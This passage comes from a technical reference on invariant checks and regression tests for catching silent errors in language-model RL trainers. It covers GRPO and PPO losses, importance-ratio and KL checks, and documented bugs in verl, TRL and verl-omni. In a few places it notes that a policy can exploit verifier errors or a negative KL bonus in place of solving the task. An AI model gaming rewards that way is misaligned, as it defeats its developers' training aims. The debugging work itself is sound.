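# Invariant checks and regression tests for catching silent errors in reinforcement learning trainers

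## How a language-model RL trainer works and how it fails without crashing

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces outputs, another program scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models apply RL late in training, to a model that can already write text, and most open models that reason at length before answering have been trained with it. For mathematics and programming, the scoring program is usually simple. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes it as extracting the final answer and comparing it with a known one, or running the generated code against unit tests.

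The software that implements this idea is complicated, and a run can finish with saved weights, a plausible reward curve and an empty error log even though the *trainer*, the program that computes losses and gradients and updates the weights, applied a wrong gradient at every step. A *silent error* is a fault that changes what the model learns without causing a crash or an error message. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced a 5.7-point loss in a model's average benchmark score, and with it the apparent gains that several research papers had reported, to two silent errors in the open training libraries DeepSpeed and OpenRLHF.

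Engineers look for silent errors by testing quantities whose correct values they know in advance. Tracing a single training step shows which quantities these are.

### One training step

*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) divides an open RL system into a generator, an environment that gives rewards, and a trainer. The generator is an inference program such as vLLM or SGLang. It is usually called the *rollout engine* because engineers call a sampled response a rollout. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) lists seven phases in one step of TRL, the company's training library: drawing prompts, generating responses, scoring them, computing advantages, running the forward and backward passes, updating the weights, and pushing the new weights to the rollout engine.

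Suppose the rollout engine writes four responses to one prompt, an arithmetic problem. It generates each response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the engine samples one token from that distribution. The engine can also return the *log-probability* of each sampled token, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it based on the preceding tokens. Logarithms are used because the product of thousands of small probabilities rounds to zero, while the sum of their logarithms does not. RL researchers call a model a *policy* when they treat it as a rule for choosing the next action. The *old policy* is the set of weights that generated the current batch, before any update on that batch.

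Suppose the first response is correct and the other three are wrong, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. A raw reward is a poor guide for the update, because a correct answer to an easy problem is no achievement. The loss therefore uses an *advantage*, which is the reward relative to some expectation. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older standard algorithm, takes the expectation from a second neural network, the critic, which learns alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which drops the critic and compares each response with the others in its group of G:

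$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. All tokens in a response share its advantage. If the four rewards were equal, the division would be 0/0 without a small constant in the denominator. With the constant, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

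Two trainers can implement this formula differently, because a standard deviation can divide the summed squares by G or by G − 1. Lambert's lecture *RL Implementation & Practice* shows the formula with G next to code that calls PyTorch's default routine, which uses G − 1. The code would return about 1.5 and −0.5. Both versions train well, but their advantages differ by 15 per cent for a group of four, so anyone comparing two trainers number by number has to know which version each one uses.

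The loss turns advantages into a direction for the weights. Its central quantity is the *importance ratio*, the current policy's probability of a token divided by the old policy's probability of it:

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

where x is the prompt and $y_{i,t}$ is token t of response i. In the form that Lambert gives, GRPO minimises

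$$L=-\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\!\Big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

*Tricks or Traps?* (2025) also defines the ratio per token, while the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes the objective with a single ratio for the whole response.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the PPO paper, introduced clipping to remove the incentive for moving the ratio outside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Taking the minimum makes the result a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the probability of a token in the correct response has risen by 30 per cent since sampling. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 1.73 = 2.25 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. The minimum is the clipped term, which is constant, so this token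 contributes no gradient. For a token in a wrong response with the same ratio, the unclipped term is −0.75 and the clipped term is −0.69. The minimum is now the unclipped term, so the gradient still lowers that token's probability. PPO uses the same expression with a separate advantage for each token.

At the first update on a fresh batch, every ratio should be one. The four advantages then cancel, so the clipped part of this loss is zero, although its gradient is not. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that training is working, even though it is the usual sign of progress in supervised training.

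The last term of the loss penalizes the current policy's KL divergence from the *reference policy*, a frozen model, normally the one training started from. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The DeepSeek-V3 report estimates it from the sampled text as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference policy's probability for that text divided by the current policy's. PPO implementations for language models usually subtract the penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. Wolfe notes in *GRPO++* that reasoning models are often trained without the penalty.

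The loss should include response tokens only. The trainer stores each response in a rectangular array, with its prompt before it and padding after it, so it multiplies the per-token losses by a *mask* of ones and zeros before adding them up. It can then average them in several ways, which give different results. Lambert works an example with one response of 5 tokens and one of 10, in which every token has a loss of 1 except the last in each response, which has 10. Averaging within each response and then across responses gives 2.35. Averaging over all tokens gives 2.2. Dividing each response's sum by a fixed length of 10 and then averaging across responses gives 1.65. Published algorithms use all three methods, so whether a line of averaging code is a bug depends on which algorithm the trainer is meant to implement.

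A batch rarely fits in memory all at once, so the trainer splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before the optimizer updates the weights. This is called gradient accumulation. Optimizers in the common Adam family also carry state from step to step, in the form of running averages of past gradients.

Finally, the new weights go to the rollout engine. In a synchronous system, the trainer and the engine wait for each other. Because long responses can take hours to generate, many systems let both run at once and accept responses from weights that are a few updates old. Chen and colleagues limited this lag to 16 steps in two of their runs. Some systems replace the weights mid-response, so a single response comes from more than one policy.

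### Two sources for the old policy's log-probabilities

The denominator of the importance ratio can come from the trainer or the rollout engine. Under *recomputation*, the trainer runs the finished responses through its own copy of the old weights to recalculate the log-probabilities. Under *bypass*, it uses the log-probabilities that the rollout engine returned with the text, which is faster because it saves a pass through the model. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that most RL frameworks recompute, including verl and OpenRLHF. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) describes both options in verl, where recomputation belongs to the "decoupled mode".

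The choice affects more than speed because the trainer and rollout engine compute slightly different probabilities for the same token under the same weights. This is called a *training-inference mismatch*. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the differences to low-level GPU routines, the order in which they add numbers, and numerical precision.

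Suppose the engine drew a token with probability 0.50, the trainer computes 0.48 for it under the same weights, and after an update the trainer computes 0.54. The ratio is 0.54/0.48 = 1.125 under recomputation and 0.54/0.50 = 1.08 under bypass. *PR2* (2026) expresses the full ratio (1.08) as the product of a system discrepancy (0.48/0.50 = 0.96) and the policy's own movement (1.125). Recomputation keeps the discrepancy out of the ratio, so the ratio looks clean, but the discrepancy stays uncorrected unless the trainer adds a separate weight for it. According to verl's documentation, assuming that the engine's and trainer's probabilities are equal is a critical implementation mistake that leads to collapse.

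### Why the errors stay out of sight

In supervised training, the dataset fixes the targets, so a correct and a faulty program process the same examples in the same order, and an engineer can compare them batch by batch. In RL, the dataset supplies only prompts, and the model writes the responses it trains on. After the first update, two programs with slightly different gradients have different models, which write different responses and earn different rewards. A difference between their training curves then no longer shows what caused it. Faults also compound. If incorrect averaging favours short answers, the next batch contains more of them.

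Noise in the rewards can also hide faults. Hugging Face describes a typical GRPO step as 64 prompts with 8 responses each, or 512 responses. If the model solves half of the problems and rewards are 0 or 1, the average reward of a batch varies around its true value with a standard deviation of at least 2.2 percentage points. In practice it varies more, because responses to a hard prompt tend to fail together. A fault that lowers the average reward by one point therefore can't be seen without averaging over many steps. The scoring program adds errors of its own. *Checking the Checkers* points out that verifier errors become part of the policy's behaviour, and concludes from a comparison of studies that whether the policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

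The least intuitive reason these errors go unnoticed is that a wrong gradient often still raises the reward. For a small step, the change in expected reward is approximately the step size times the inner product of the true gradient and the direction in which the weights actually move. Any direction less than 90 degrees from the true gradient therefore raises the expected reward. A trainer that gives long responses too much weight, or loses part of each batch, will usually stay within that range. Its reward curve still rises, although it learns more slowly or learns something slightly different.

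*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows how long this can last by comparing two runs of a 30-billion-parameter model that differed only in the rollout engine. One used vLLM, whose probabilities deviated slightly from the trainer's, and the other used VeXact, an engine written to match the trainer bit for bit. The vLLM run improved at first, and anyone who stopped it at step 250 would have seen a rising reward curve. After step 280, its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, while the VeXact run's rose to 0.753. A model can also get worse from the start while its reward rises. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book of failed and repaired training runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

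*MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) observes that anomalies caused by small inconsistencies in weight transfer, precision or configuration often emerge only after prolonged training, and that their causes remain hard to identify even then. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025), which studied bugs in the libraries underneath such trainers, found that nearly every common root cause could produce either a crash or incorrect functionality, so knowing the type of mistake is not enough to predict whether it will cause a crash.

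### Invariant checks, regression tests and monitored metrics

In software testing, a *test oracle* is anything used to judge whether an output is correct, such as a formula, a second program, a recorded result or a person who knows the answer. The end product of an RL run usually has no oracle. Nobody can say in advance what reward a new model should reach on new data at step 500, so a disappointing reward may mean a bug, a poor learning rate or a hard dataset. Developers can instead test intermediate quantities that do have an oracle.

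An *invariant check* asserts something that must hold in any correct run. The expected result comes from the mathematics of the algorithm, so the check needs no earlier run to compare with, and it often takes only one batch. For example, the same weights should give the same token the same probability, whichever program computes it. *Add New Models*, NVIDIA's guide for its NeMo RL trainer, applies this check by having developers compare a new model's log-probabilities across several training and inference programs. Because floating-point arithmetic rounds, such a check needs a tolerance, and one that is too large lets real errors through. An invariant check covers only the property it asserts, so a trainer that passes this one can still reward the wrong answers.

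A *regression test* compares new code's behaviour with a recorded result from code believed correct. That trusted run or implementation, called the *reference run*, is the test's oracle. *vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) describes such a comparison, in which engineers moved the trainer PipelineRL to a new version of vLLM and made four fixes before its runs matched those with the old version. A regression test can catch faults that nobody thought to write an assertion for, but it misses any error that the new code shares with the reference.

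A *monitored metric* is a number that engineers watch during training but that has no known correct value. In a lecture, Lambert gives illustrative healthy ranges for some of these metrics. For example, Lambert treats a clip fraction (the share of tokens on which clipping takes effect) of 5 to 30 per cent as healthy and 0 per cent as a sign of trouble. But Lambert explains that a trainer that makes one update per batch never clips, so its clip fraction should always be 0 per cent. Experts also disagree about which way some metrics should move. Lambert considers a slow decrease in entropy (the spread of the model's next-token probabilities) healthy, whereas Wolfe quotes a training team that found a slow increase beneficial.

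Metrics can also look normal during a failure. In a second experiment with a smaller model, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tracked a run with recomputation whose reward dropped from about 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps. Estimates of the KL divergence between the current and old policies remained close to those of the healthy run throughout. Metrics are still worth logging because engineers can use them to decide when to investigate. A metric becomes a check once someone can state the value it must have under a given configuration.

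### Seven classes of silent error

This reference groups documented bugs into the seven classes below by the part of the training step they corrupt, because that is more useful for choosing a check than the root cause. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* sorts bugs by root cause, such as API misuse or a configuration error.

1. **Meaning or precision of log-probabilities.** The number is the log-probability of something else, or has too few accurate digits: by default vLLM V1 returns values from before temperature scaling, which are not the final probabilities it samples from.
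2. **Stale weights or caches.** The rollout engine generates with older weights than the design allows, or the trainer reuses a stored value where the loss needs a fresh one.
3. **Token alignment and masks.** Log-probabilities sit one position away from their tokens, or the loss includes prompt tokens or padding.
4. **Loss averaging.** Tokens or responses carry the wrong weight, for instance because the trainer averages the averages of micro-batches with unequal numbers of tokens.
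5. **Gradient accumulation and optimizer state.** The loss is right, but part of its gradient never reaches the optimizer, or the optimizer's running averages are wrong.
6. **Rewards, advantages and episode boundaries.** A response gets the wrong score, a group mixes responses to different prompts, or the reward lands on the last padded position instead of the last generated token, where the episode (one complete response or conversation) ends.
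7. **Reference policy and KL penalty.** The reference model is the wrong one or is not frozen, or the penalty has the wrong sign, size or formula.

A bug belongs to the class where it originates, even if its first symptom suggests another class. For example, if a weight transfer fails, the rollout engine keeps sampling from old weights, and the first visible symptom is a gap between its log-probabilities and the trainer's. This looks like a precision problem (class 1), but the fault is in class 2, and increasing precision won't fix it.

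## An importance ratio of one on the first on-policy step

Until the optimizer makes its first update on a new batch, the current and old policies have the same weights, so every token's importance ratio should be one. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a guide to reproducing PPO on video games and other simulated tasks, recommends checking this on the first mini-batch of the first epoch. If the ratios differ from one, according to the guide, the program "has not reconstructed the probability distributions used in rollouts". The loss function already has both log-probabilities needed for the check.

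### Why the loss can be zero when the gradient is not

A ratio of one lies inside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so clipping changes nothing and both terms of the minimum equal the advantage. The gradient of the ratio is the ratio times the gradient of the log-probability. When the ratio is one, that factor disappears, and without the KL term the gradient of the GRPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})$$

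This is the plain policy gradient, known as REINFORCE, which is older than PPO and has no clipping.

The loss value is much less informative, because when every ratio is one, it equals minus the average advantage. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with a single token and gives "yes" a probability of 0.25. It samples "yes" once and "no" three times, and "yes" is correct. The advantages are 1.73 for "yes" and −0.58 for each "no", as in the earlier arithmetic problem, so they cancel and the loss is zero. If the model's only weight is the log-odds of "yes", raising it increases the log-probability of "yes" at a rate of 0.75 and lowers that of "no" at a rate of 0.25. The gradient of the loss is −(1.73 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.58 × 0.25)/4 = −0.43, so the optimizer makes "yes" more likely.

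The loss is zero only if the trainer averages over the tokens in each response before averaging across responses. If it averages over all tokens at once, and the correct response has 100 tokens while each of the three wrong ones has 200, the first loss is −(100 × 1.73 − 600 × 0.58)/700 = 0.25. Both values are correct for the averaging rule that produces them.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the on-policy loss with the current policy in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. It labels the denominator "no grad", which means the software treats it as a constant when differentiating. If a programmer leaves this out, the ratio is one for any weights, so its derivative is zero. The ratio check still passes and the loss has the expected value, but the model learns nothing from its rewards. An engineer should therefore also confirm that the gradient is nonzero on a batch with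 some nonzero advantages.

### Writing the assertion

In PyTorch, the assertion takes a few lines:

```python
# first mini-batch of a fresh batch, before optimizer.step(), dropout off
gap = (logp - old_logp).abs()[loss_mask.bool()]
assert gap.numel() > 0
assert gap.max() < tolerance
```

The optimizer takes one step per mini-batch (see verl's *best practices.rst*), so only the first mini-batch must have a ratio of one. Every micro-batch in it must meet this condition, because accumulating gradients doesn't change the weights. If the first micro-batch passes and later ones fail, the optimizer may be updating too early.

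The check should run at the start of every batch, or at least of the first two. The current, old and reference policies usually all have the same weights at the first step of a run, so a trainer that uses the reference policy's log-probabilities instead of the old policy's passes the check on the first batch and fails only on the second. The same happens if the trainer saves the first batch's weights as the old policy and never refreshes them.

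The comparison should cover only the tokens that contribute to the loss. In Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the source code of TRL's GRPO trainer, these are the response tokens, excluding any text that a tool returned. Padding positions can hold arbitrary numbers, so including them would cause false alarms. The assertion that at least one token remains prevents an empty mask from passing the test. When training runs on several GPUs, the test needs the maximum difference across all of them.

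Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training, so two passes with the same weights give different probabilities. The test has to turn dropout off for both passes.

**Tolerance.** Even without dropout, the two numbers may not agree exactly. In 2025, the contributor sahilpatelsp reported that verl's training backends gave different log-probabilities when they processed the same batch twice. An engineer can measure this noise by running one batch through the trainer twice, then set the tolerance a little above the largest difference. Under bypass, the tolerance must be looser because the two numbers come from different programs whose numerical results don't match.

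Whether a small error causes clipping also depends on the clip interval. The Hugging Face documentation gives settings for GSPO, a variant of GRPO with one ratio per response, that clip at 0.0003 below one and 0.0004 above. If every token's log-probability is off by 0.001 in the same direction, the GSPO ratio is off by about 0.001, which puts it outside that interval. With the ε of 0.2 used in the earlier examples, the same error would not cause clipping.

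### Why an average is not enough

Trainers usually log averages over a batch, and averages can hide large errors. Suppose the old log-probabilities of three tokens are −0.1, −2.0 and −0.5, and a bug shifts the current ones by one position, wrapping the first value round to the end, so they become −2.0, −0.5 and −0.1. The log-ratios are then −1.9, 1.5 and 0.4, which average zero, but the ratios are about 0.15, 4.5 and 1.5.

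In verl's loss code, the `ppo_kl` metric is the average of the old log-probability minus the current one, without an absolute value, so it would be exactly zero in this example. A real off-by-one error rarely wraps around, but the sum still cancels except at the two ends. If the end values differ by 2 in a response of 1,000 tokens, the average has a magnitude of 0.002. The ICLR Blog Track guide treats values of its own KL estimate below 0.02 as normal.

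Averaging the ratios themselves reveals the shift but misses a different error. Suppose the rollout engine gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while the trainer gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Half of the samples have a ratio of 1.2 and half have 0.8, so the average is one. In general, when tokens are sampled from the old policy, the expected ratio is the sum of π_old × (π_θ/π_old) over the vocabulary. This simplifies to the sum of the current policy's probabilities, which is one however much the two policies differ.

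| Statistic | Correct value | Shifted by one token | Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-ratio | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Mean ratio | 1 | 2.04 | 1 |
| Largest absolute log-ratio | 0 | 1.9 | 0.22 |

Only the last row shows a large deviation in both cases. Hugging Face's TRL already logs a similar number when it samples with vLLM and corrects for the engine's probabilities. It records the largest absolute difference, over unmasked tokens, between the engine's log-probabilities and the recomputed ones.

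The clip fraction should also be zero at the first update, but it is a weak test. In verl's code, a token counts as clipped only if clipping changes its loss. A token with a ratio of 1.15 therefore never counts when ε is 0.2, and neither does any token in a group whose responses all received the same reward.

### A rounding error in verl-omni

verl-omni extends verl to models that generate images. An image model of this kind starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, it samples a slightly cleaner array of numbers, called latents, and the log-probability of that sample plays the part of a token's log-probability in the clipped loss.

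verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls* describes a bug that showed up at step 1, before any weight update. The mean ratio was consistently below one, at about 0.99996. The clip fraction and the KL estimate were too high, and all of the clipping was on the lower side.

The cause was a conversion between number formats. The sampling code computed each log-probability from latents in float32 (32-bit), then converted the latents to bfloat16 (16-bit) for storage. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, so a latent of 1.2385 becomes 1.2422. The trainer later calculated the probability of the rounded latents and compared it with that of the original ones.

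Rounding can also explain why the error went in one direction. Suppose the sampler adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and a latent lies at a distance e from the mean. A rounding error of δ changes its log-density by −(2eδ + δ²)/2σ². The eδ term is positive for some latents and negative for others, so it largely cancels when the trainer averages over the thousands of latents in an image. The δ² term always lowers the log-density, so a ratio calculated from the average tends to fall just below one.

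The developers fixed the bug by keeping the stored latents in float32. They also added an assertion that rejects model outputs in a less precise format. Their measurements at step 1 were:

| Metric | Bypass, before the fix | Bypass, after the fix | No bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL estimate | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Clip fraction | 12% | 9% | 1% |

The fix removed less than a tenth of the KL estimate under bypass. The verl-omni project attributes the rest to differences between the attention routines of vLLM and PyTorch, and considers it unavoidable when using two different programs. The faulty and repaired versions would therefore have been hard to tell apart with a threshold on the KL estimate. The direction of the errors was a better clue, since there is no obvious reason for ordinary numerical noise to push every clipped ratio the same way. An average error this small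 would probably not have shown up in the clip fraction of a language-model trainer with ε at 0.2.

The same mistake appeared in a second piece of sampling code, which handles several image requests at once. The ratio returned to one when the developers switched that code off and left the model and configuration unchanged.

A third bug, unrelated to rounding, also raised the KL estimate at step 1. The rollout engine calculated position encodings, which represent each token's position, from the number of valid tokens in the prompt, while the training side used the padded length. Storing the latents in float32 did not remove this error. A failed ratio check shows that two probabilities disagree, but the engineer still has to find the cause.

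### Errors that cancel

The rounding bug was most visible under bypass. Under recomputation, the trainer calculates both the old and the current log-probabilities from the same rounded latents, so the error cancels in the ratio. The stored latents are still less precise than they should be, which is a problem in standard training too, according to verl-omni.

Many other faults cancel in the same way, because under recomputation one function usually produces both log-probabilities. If it applies the wrong temperature or reads every log-probability one position too early, both contain the same error and the ratio is still one. If a weight transfer fails and the rollout engine samples from old weights, both log-probabilities still come from the trainer's current weights, so the ratio is again one. Bypass is a stronger test for all of these faults, because the old log-probabilities come from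 the rollout engine, which is a separate program. A team that trains with recomputation can therefore still benefit from running a test batch with bypass, if it requests log-probabilities computed after temperature scaling and accepts a looser tolerance.

The check can't detect errors outside the ratio. It still passes if the trainer averages the loss wrongly, mixes up rewards, or includes prompt tokens in the mask, since prompt tokens also have a ratio of one. verl-omni documents one such error, in which the image sampler added exploratory noise at different steps for different responses to the same prompt, so their rewards differed for reasons unrelated to what the policy had chosen. A run with this fault collapsed after 28 steps, while one that used the same noise steps for all responses on a GPU lasted for more than 181 steps. The ratio doesn't include the reward, so checking it at the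 first update could not have exposed the fault.

### Libraries in which the check cannot fail

Some trainers avoid the extra computation or noise of calculating the old log-probabilities separately by using a *detached* copy of the current ones, which the software treats as a constant. This is mathematically correct if a batch gets only one update, but it makes the ratio one by construction, so testing the ratio doesn't check how the trainer calculates probabilities.

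According to a comment in its code, TRL uses a detached copy of the current log-probabilities as the old ones when the trainer goes through each batch once (`num_iterations` is 1) and makes at most one optimizer update per batch (`steps_per_generation` is no larger than `gradient_accumulation_steps`). The comment makes an exception for vLLM, because TRL then needs separately calculated old log-probabilities to correct for the engine's. Since a detached copy always gives a ratio of one, the assertion can catch errors only in configurations where TRL calculates the old log-probabilities separately.

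A failing check led sahilpatelsp to find that two passes over the same batch disagreed, and to propose that verl use a detached copy of the new log-probabilities as the old ones in on-policy training. The maintainers merged the change in August 2025. It removes a source of noise from the loss, but it also hides any larger discrepancy between the two passes. verl's loss function receives the old log-probabilities as an argument, so an engineer has to read the calling code to see whether they are a copy. For the image trainer, verl-omni's *Source code for verl_omni.workers.utils.losses* (2026) instead reads the old log-probabilities from the stored batch, which is why the rounding bug could show up in the ratio.

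A trainer can also use a detached copy by accident. The GRPO code in EasyDeL, a training library built on JAX, uses a detached copy of the current log-probabilities if the batch contains no old ones. TRL's loss function has the same fallback. If a bug drops the stored values in a run that makes several updates per batch, the ratio stays at one for every update, so clipping never takes effect and no error appears.

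An engineer can find out which case applies by adding 0.1 to every old log-probability just before the loss function runs. This should lower every ratio to about 0.905. If the ratios stay at one, the loss is not using those values. In TRL, setting `num_iterations` to 2 for a short test makes the trainer calculate the old log-probabilities separately, so the check is meaningful on the first update.

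### Later mini-batches and asynchronous training

After the first optimizer update, the ratio should move away from one. If it is still exactly one for every token in the second mini-batch, the trainer may be using a detached copy, or the update may not have changed the weights. How far the ratio should move depends on the learning rate and the data, so a test can't assert an exact value. The ICLR Blog Track guide's figure of 0.02 for the KL estimate is useful here for monitoring, although it comes from experience with much smaller models.

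In asynchronous training under bypass, the ratio can differ from one at the first update even in correct code, because the weights have changed since the engine generated the batch. *Training–Inference Mismatch and Asynchronous Frameworks* points out that such a batch often comes from several policy versions, so there may be no single set of old weights that generated all of it.

Recomputing the old log-probabilities gives a ratio of one again, but this can be misleading. In the asynchronous pipeline that nano-verl's *Recipe* describes, the trainer waits for responses that the engine began generating during the previous step, calculates their old log-probabilities with its latest weights, and then updates the model. The first ratio is therefore one even though an earlier version of the weights generated the responses. In Li's notation, the difference between the two versions belongs in a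 separate weight, π_old/π_rollout, which a ratio check does not examine.

One way to test an asynchronous trainer is to label each response with the version of the weights that generated it, load that version into the trainer, and compare log-probabilities. This requires saved copies of the weights, and a label for every token if the engine changes weights mid-response.

Setting the learning rate to zero takes less work. Updates then leave the weights unchanged, so the ratio should be one, within the tolerance for bypass, in every mini-batch and at any lag. This tests whether the pipeline matches each log-probability to the right token and response. It can't reveal a failed weight transfer, because the old and new weights are the same.

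## Zero KL divergence from the reference policy at initialization

A trainer with a KL penalty compares the current policy with both the old policy and the reference policy. Training normally starts from a copy of the reference policy, so before the first update the current and reference policies should give every token the same log-probability, and every estimate of the KL divergence between them should be zero. The assertion from the previous section can test this with the reference policy's log-probabilities in place of `old_logp`. The check doesn't apply when the trained model starts from different weights, as when a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

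### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

An exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to compute, so trainers estimate it from the tokens they sampled. For one token, let r be the reference policy's probability divided by the current policy's. (This is the ρ of the DeepSeek-V3 formula, not the importance ratio.) Three estimates are in common use:

$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2,\qquad k_3=r-1-\log r$$

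The average of k1 over tokens drawn from the current policy is the KL divergence by definition. The extra term in k3, r − 1, averages zero over the same tokens, so k3 has the same expected value and usually less noise. k2 only approximates the KL divergence.

If the two models are equal, r is 1 and all three estimates are zero on every token. Suppose instead that they differ on a three-token response:

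| Token | Current | Reference | r | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.800 | 0.223 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.125 | −0.118 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.250 | −0.223 | 0.027 |
| Mean | | | | −0.039 | 0.019 |

The mean of k1 is negative, although a KL divergence can't be, because of sampling noise. The response happened to contain two tokens that the reference policy prefers. Noise is unlikely to produce a large negative total, however. If the current policy generated the batch, the chance that k1 summed over all its tokens falls below −c is at most e^(−c), by Markov's inequality. The total of −0.118 here is unremarkable, but a total of −20 would happen less than once in a hundred million batches. In a batch of 512 responses, that total is an average of only −0.04 per response.

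k3 can't be negative on any token, because r − 1 is at least log r for every positive r. A negative value therefore means that the formula is wrong, for instance because someone added log r instead of subtracting it. The exception is rounding. When the log-probabilities differ by about 0.0001, k3 is smaller than the rounding error of a 32-bit number near 1, and the computed result can fall just below zero. Using the library function `expm1` for r − 1 avoids this.

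The assertion should compare log-probabilities, because k3 shrinks small differences. Near r = 1, k3 is about half the square of the log-probability difference, so an error of 0.01 on every token gives a k3 of 0.00005. A reply in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* mentions a logged KL that rose from about 0.0004 to 0.0006. If that is k3, the lower figure corresponds to a typical log-probability difference of about 0.03. A difference that size could be ordinary drift after a few updates, but before the first update it would be worth investigating.

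### What a non-zero start can mean

A large difference on most tokens suggests that the trainer loaded the wrong checkpoint as the reference policy. Comparing the two sets of weights confirms or rules this out. If the weights match, the next possible cause is dropout, which would make two passes of the current policy over the same batch produce different outputs.

Differences in precision usually produce a smaller gap. If a team holds the reference policy in bfloat16 to save memory while the trainer keeps its weights in float32, the gap should close when both use float32. Padding errors depend on how the trainer assembles the batch, so they disappear when it processes one response at a time without padding. A template error arises if the reference policy runs as a separate service that receives text and adds its own markers for the user's and assistant's turns. The two models then score the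 same response after different prompts, which an engineer can see by printing the token IDs each one receives.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) allow the same test with one copy of the model. An adapter leaves the original weight matrix W frozen and adds the product BA of two small trainable matrices. B normally starts at zero, so the product is zero and the adapted model is identical to the original. The trainer gets the reference log-probabilities by switching the adapter off. Loading the wrong base checkpoint can't make the KL nonzero, because both policies share it. But if an earlier stage of training is stored in an adapter and the trainer switches that off too, the reference policy becomes the model from before that stage and the KL starts above zero.

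The KL is also zero at initialization if the "frozen" reference policy is mistakenly another name for the model being trained, but then it stays at zero. The engineer should therefore check that the KL changes after a few updates. Lambert advises that it should increase gradually, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a GRPO run of the OLMo-2-7B model in which it rises and then fluctuates. That run had β = 0, so the team measured the KL without penalizing it. The TRL-style code in *Overview of RL for LLMs*, however, runs the reference policy only if β is not zero, so a test of that code has to set a small β.

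When one function computes both policies' log-probabilities, a shift by one position or a wrong temperature affects both equally and cancels, so the KL divergence is still zero at initialization. The same errors cancel in the importance ratio when the trainer recomputes the old log-probabilities. The same KL estimators can also compare the current policy with the old one to detect a mismatch between training and inference.

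### Negative KL in TRL

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, an older guide to TRL, describes a fault that passes the check at initialization and appears later. When PPO includes the KL penalty in the reward, a negative KL estimate turns the penalty into a bonus, and increasing that bonus may be easier for the model than raising its score.

The guide attributes persistent negative values to generation settings that stop the program from sampling purely from the model, such as top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens. Suppose the current policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the reference policy gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The true KL divergence is 0.081. With k = 2, the program never draws the third token, and k1 averages −0.058 however many tokens it samples. At initialization, k1 would be zero because r is 1 for every token, no matter how the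 program chose it.

Another cause of a negative k1 is a minimum length, which makes the program ignore the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. The guide attributes this to a model that gives the token a very low probability, but the probability has to be high for k1 to become negative. If the model puts most of its probability on ending the text, every token the program draws instead has a low probability under the current policy. The recommended settings turn off the minimum length, top-k sampling and top-p sampling.

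Switching to k3 would hide this fault. In the top-k example, k3 averages 0.085, close to the true 0.081. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source the result is still nonnegative but no longer estimates either KL divergence. Logging k1 and k3 together is a better safeguard because their difference, r − 1, should average zero, and here it averages 0.143.

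TRL printed a warning when the KL went negative. In the forum post *Unstable PPO training*, a user reported a value of −5529.82, which is too far below zero to be sampling noise, and the warning listed the generation settings as a possible cause. TRL had also skipped a batch because its average importance ratio was about 2 × 10¹⁵. The importance ratio doesn't involve the reference policy, so a ratio that large is a reason to check the trainer's other log-probabilities too.

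### A correct value with the wrong gradient
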